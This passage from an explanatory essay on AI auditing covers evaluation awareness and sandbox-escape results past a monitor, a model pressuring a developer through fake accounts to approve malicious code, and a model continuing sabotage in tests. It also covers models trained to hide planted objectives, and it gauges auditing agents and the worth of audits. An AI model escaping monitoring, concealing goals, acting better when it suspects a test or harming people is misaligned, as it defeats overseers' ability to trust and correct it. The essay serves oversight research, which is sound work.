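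AISI also asked models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version AISI tested had its safeguards switched off, but it refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

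Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2, published in November, gives a lower figure for evaluation awareness because it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly that activity indicates awareness of a test. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator connected this awareness to a particular choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

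A model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it, so the figures of 96% and 43% don't contradict each other. But neither figure measures how much worse the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test, which is the auditor's main question. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size of this effect, or even its direction.

### When awareness makes behaviour worse

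A model that thinks a situation is simulated may behave worse than it would otherwise. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code.

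Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its arguments for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a belief that no real people were involved can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

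Good behaviour deserves more suspicion when a model recognises the test. In another set of AISI tests, models acted as research agents inside AI companies and received tasks in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. AISI urged caution because evaluation awareness is growing and it tested only a limited range of behaviours. Opus 4.7's score could mean that it is safer than the others or that it was better at recognising the test.

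Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed after the July incident about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated.

### Measuring the effect inside the network

One way to settle such a disagreement is to weaken the model's awareness of the test and run the test again. Researchers first record the network's activity on texts that are obviously tests and texts that are obviously from real use, and look for internal features that differ between them. They then rerun the audit with those features suppressed. As with the altered images earlier, they also need a control run, in which they suppress unrelated features by the same amount. The estimate is

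effect of awareness = misbehaviour with test features suppressed − misbehaviour with unrelated features suppressed.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of 1,000 scenarios when run normally, 6% when the test features are suppressed and 2% in the control run. The effect of suppressing the test features is the difference between the last two rates, 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. An auditor who reported only the original 1% would have badly underestimated the problem.

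Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that suppressing some of these features made misbehaviour moderately more common. This is a more direct test than the scores for Mythos 5.2 because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. The scores depend on an investigator and a judge interpreting the readouts correctly.

This method still relies on the features representing what the researchers think they represent. A feature that is active during tests might represent fiction, danger or an unusually tidy prompt. If it represents danger, suppressing it could make the model reckless, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the increase in misbehaviour to the model no longer recognising the test. The auditor could also miss a real effect, because the network may represent evaluation awareness in other features that the researchers didn't find. If suppressing the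 features doesn't change the model's behaviour, that is therefore only weak evidence that awareness has no effect.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic bases its judgement of risk on its experience with earlier models and the training processes it used, as well as on tests. Arguments from experience and training could in principle separate hypotheses that no test can separate, by making one of them less plausible from the start. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

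### Searching for a planted objective

To measure how often audits succeed, researchers need models whose faults are already known. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever its training data implied would earn a high score from a reward model, which is a program that scores answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited other biases described only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits. It also learned not to admit the objective when asked.

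Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that access matters, but it can't show how much, because the restricted group had only one team. It also can't show which kind of access mattered most, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. The data was unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the biases in plain language, so a team that searched for the right words could read about the fault directly. Such documents usually don't exist when a fault develops by accident.

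All four teams also examined the same faulty model. No team examined a sound model, so the exercise could not measure a false-alarm rate.

### Automated auditors

Teams of researchers are expensive, and companies now release new models every few months. AI agents can run many more investigations than human teams can. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's regular checks include agents that search for misbehaviour, fixed tests, and monitoring during training and internal use.

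In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, also from 2025, Anthropic gave an agent the same model that the four teams had examined. A single investigation found the planted objective 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. If investigations succeeded independently, ten of them would include at least one success 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But someone would still have to work out which report was right, and that can be as hard as the investigation.

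*AuditBench*, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, covers a wider range of faults. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. These behaviours include excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers gave an investigating agent different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour with each set.

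Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, which could miss or misinterpret the useful clues they produced. The most effective tools used a second language model to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Tools that examined the network's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's answers. This seems to conflict with the result from the human teams, but the team that failed in 2025 had no such agent, and the faults were different.

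The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, and extra training against confessing made auditing harder still. When a company quotes one detection rate for its auditing agent, that rate therefore depends partly on the faults the company chose to plant.

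### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Someone chose each one, so it can usually be described in a sentence, and the auditor knows there is something to look for. A natural fault may be a slight tendency that appears only in long tasks, or several weak tendencies that do harm only together. Developers also usually plant a fault late in training, and it may leave clearer traces in the network than one that developed gradually.

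Natural faults could be easier to find than planted ones in some ways, because the people who trained the model had no wish to hide them, whereas researchers deliberately make planted faults hard to uncover. A natural fault may also show up in thousands of ordinary conversations before anybody runs an audit.

Real incidents provide a small sample of faults that nobody designed to suit an experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light. Researchers could give the models involved to auditors who haven't heard of the incidents and see whether they find the problem. The sample would exclude faults that nobody has noticed.

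### How much a verdict is worth

Suppose 5% of models have a serious fault, and an audit catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are faulty, and the audit flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. A flagged model is then faulty with probability

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%,

and a model that passes is faulty with probability

10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%.

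Most of the faults the audit reports are therefore false alarms, even though the audit is fairly accurate. A pass reduces the probability of a fault from 5% to about 1%, which may still be too high for a model that millions of people will use.

Evaluation awareness makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is sound. Suppose an audit flags 10% of sound models and 80% of faulty models that don't recognise it, but only 10% of faulty models that do. If half of the faulty models recognise the audit, the overall catch rate falls from 80% to 45%.

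| Faulty models that recognise the audit | Catch rate | Flagged model is faulty | Passed model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Half | 45% | 19% | 3.1% |
| All | 10% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the audit has no value, but its results look better than in the first row because it flags 100 models instead of 135. A company that saw the number of flags fall from one generation of models to the next might conclude that its models were improving.

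A second audit helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose auditors re-examine the 135 flagged models in the first row with an independent method that has the same error rates. It would flag 32 of the 40 faulty models and about 10 of the 95 sound ones, so a model flagged twice would be faulty about 77% of the time. Repeating the first method would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

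### Which evidence people will act on

If auditors can't judge a model by its behaviour in tests, they could judge the calculations that produced that behaviour. Marks argued for this in the 2024 post that posed the problem of identical classifiers. Supervisors normally approve or reject a model's outputs. When they can't tell good outputs from bad ones, they could instead assess whether the model reached its output by the process they intended.

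Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals probably wouldn't persuade the people who have to act on it. Suppose an interpretability tool indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is no accident, but nobody can understand how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Withdrawing the model might cost the company a great deal of money, and the post argues that executives and officials wouldn't do it on this evidence, even if the tool had strong theoretical and experimental support. The post predicts the same response to a probe for deception that is active at suspicious moments. To justify drastic action, the evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

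The post still lists several uses for internal methods. They could help auditors find a prompt on which the model does something plainly bad, if the auditors don't search so hard that any model would look guilty. They could support one interpretation of a suspicious act, such as an attempt to sabotage research. Staff who believe the evidence could take precautions that require little effort. Developers could use a detector to check whether a change in training removes the fault. But training directly against the detector carries the same risk as training against a chain-of-thought monitor.

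The two positions are closer than they look. Redwood Research accepts internal evidence that behaviour directly supports, for instance if malign reasoning inside a network also predicts what the model does. The disagreement matters most when there is no such behavioural evidence, which is when Marks considers interpretability most valuable and when others would be hardest to convince.

The pneumonia project described earlier is a partial counterexample to Redwood's argument. Its members rejected their most accurate model before it had harmed a patient, because a different model had learned an absurd rule about asthma. But acting on that evidence was easy, because any doctor could understand the rule and the project had another usable model. An unnamed feature in a commercial language model is not so easily understood, and the developer has no other usable model to turn to. People may become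 more willing to trust interpretability tools if the tools' predictions are repeatedly correct, much as doctors trust blood tests without knowing the chemistry. Tests on models with planted faults could begin such a record, but only if they also include sound models and report the false alarms.

Konrad and colleagues want to stop basing the decision on explanations. They point out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, and rely instead on exams, supervision, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. They also cite a medical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal activity and how well the model's answers reflected it. They would use internal evidence alongside tests, independent review and the views of affected people.

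Their comparison with surgeons is weaker for models that recognise tests. A surgeon might also behave better in front of an examiner, but colleagues see the surgeon's ordinary work every day, and patients' outcomes eventually become known. The proposal therefore depends heavily on monitoring after release, which AISI has found is becoming harder. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), and had already warned there that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention.

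### Who can act on an audit

AI auditors have often had the competence that effective challenge requires in a bank, but not much of the independence or standing.

The research organisation METR, for example, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release for the ability to speed up AI research, not for hidden faults. METR (2026) says that it worked under an unpaid agreement, accessed the model through its programming interface and relied partly on information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

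A related review had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's August argument that the risk was low. They worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers who see only published reviews can't tell how often a company has vetoed one. The reviewers expect later work to have different terms, following an announcement by Anthropic about independent evaluators.

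*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators better access by having them work inside a company. They would test specific claims the company makes, for instance that its monitors cover all internal uses of its models, would detect a model running without authorisation, and are trustworthy. A first pilot with OpenAI has been announced. This arrangement would let evaluators examine ordinary internal use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, but it could also make them more dependent on the company's goodwill.

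AISI is more independent because it is part of the British government. However, it is a research organisation rather than a regulator, so it can publish a worrying result but cannot stop a release.

Outside auditing will soon become more common. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist. An FDA reviewer can keep a device off the market, but these commitments are voluntary, and an auditor hired under them will depend on the company, or on a government with other powers, to act on the findings.

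Konrad and colleagues suggest checking such arrangements with six yes-or-no questions about each use of a model: whether its scope is defined, whether outsiders can check its outputs, whether someone monitors it, whether a named party is accountable, whether affected people can appeal, and whether there are agreed conditions for withdrawing it. A single "no" is enough to withhold permission. A company with excellent tests and a respected auditor would still fail if nobody had decided in advance which findings would stop a release.

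Redwood Research raises a similar possibility, a binding contract that takes effect when a detector or an audit gives a certain result. This would partly avoid having to persuade executives after the fact, because they would have agreed on what evidence would be sufficient before they knew which model it would affect or how much withdrawing that model would cost.
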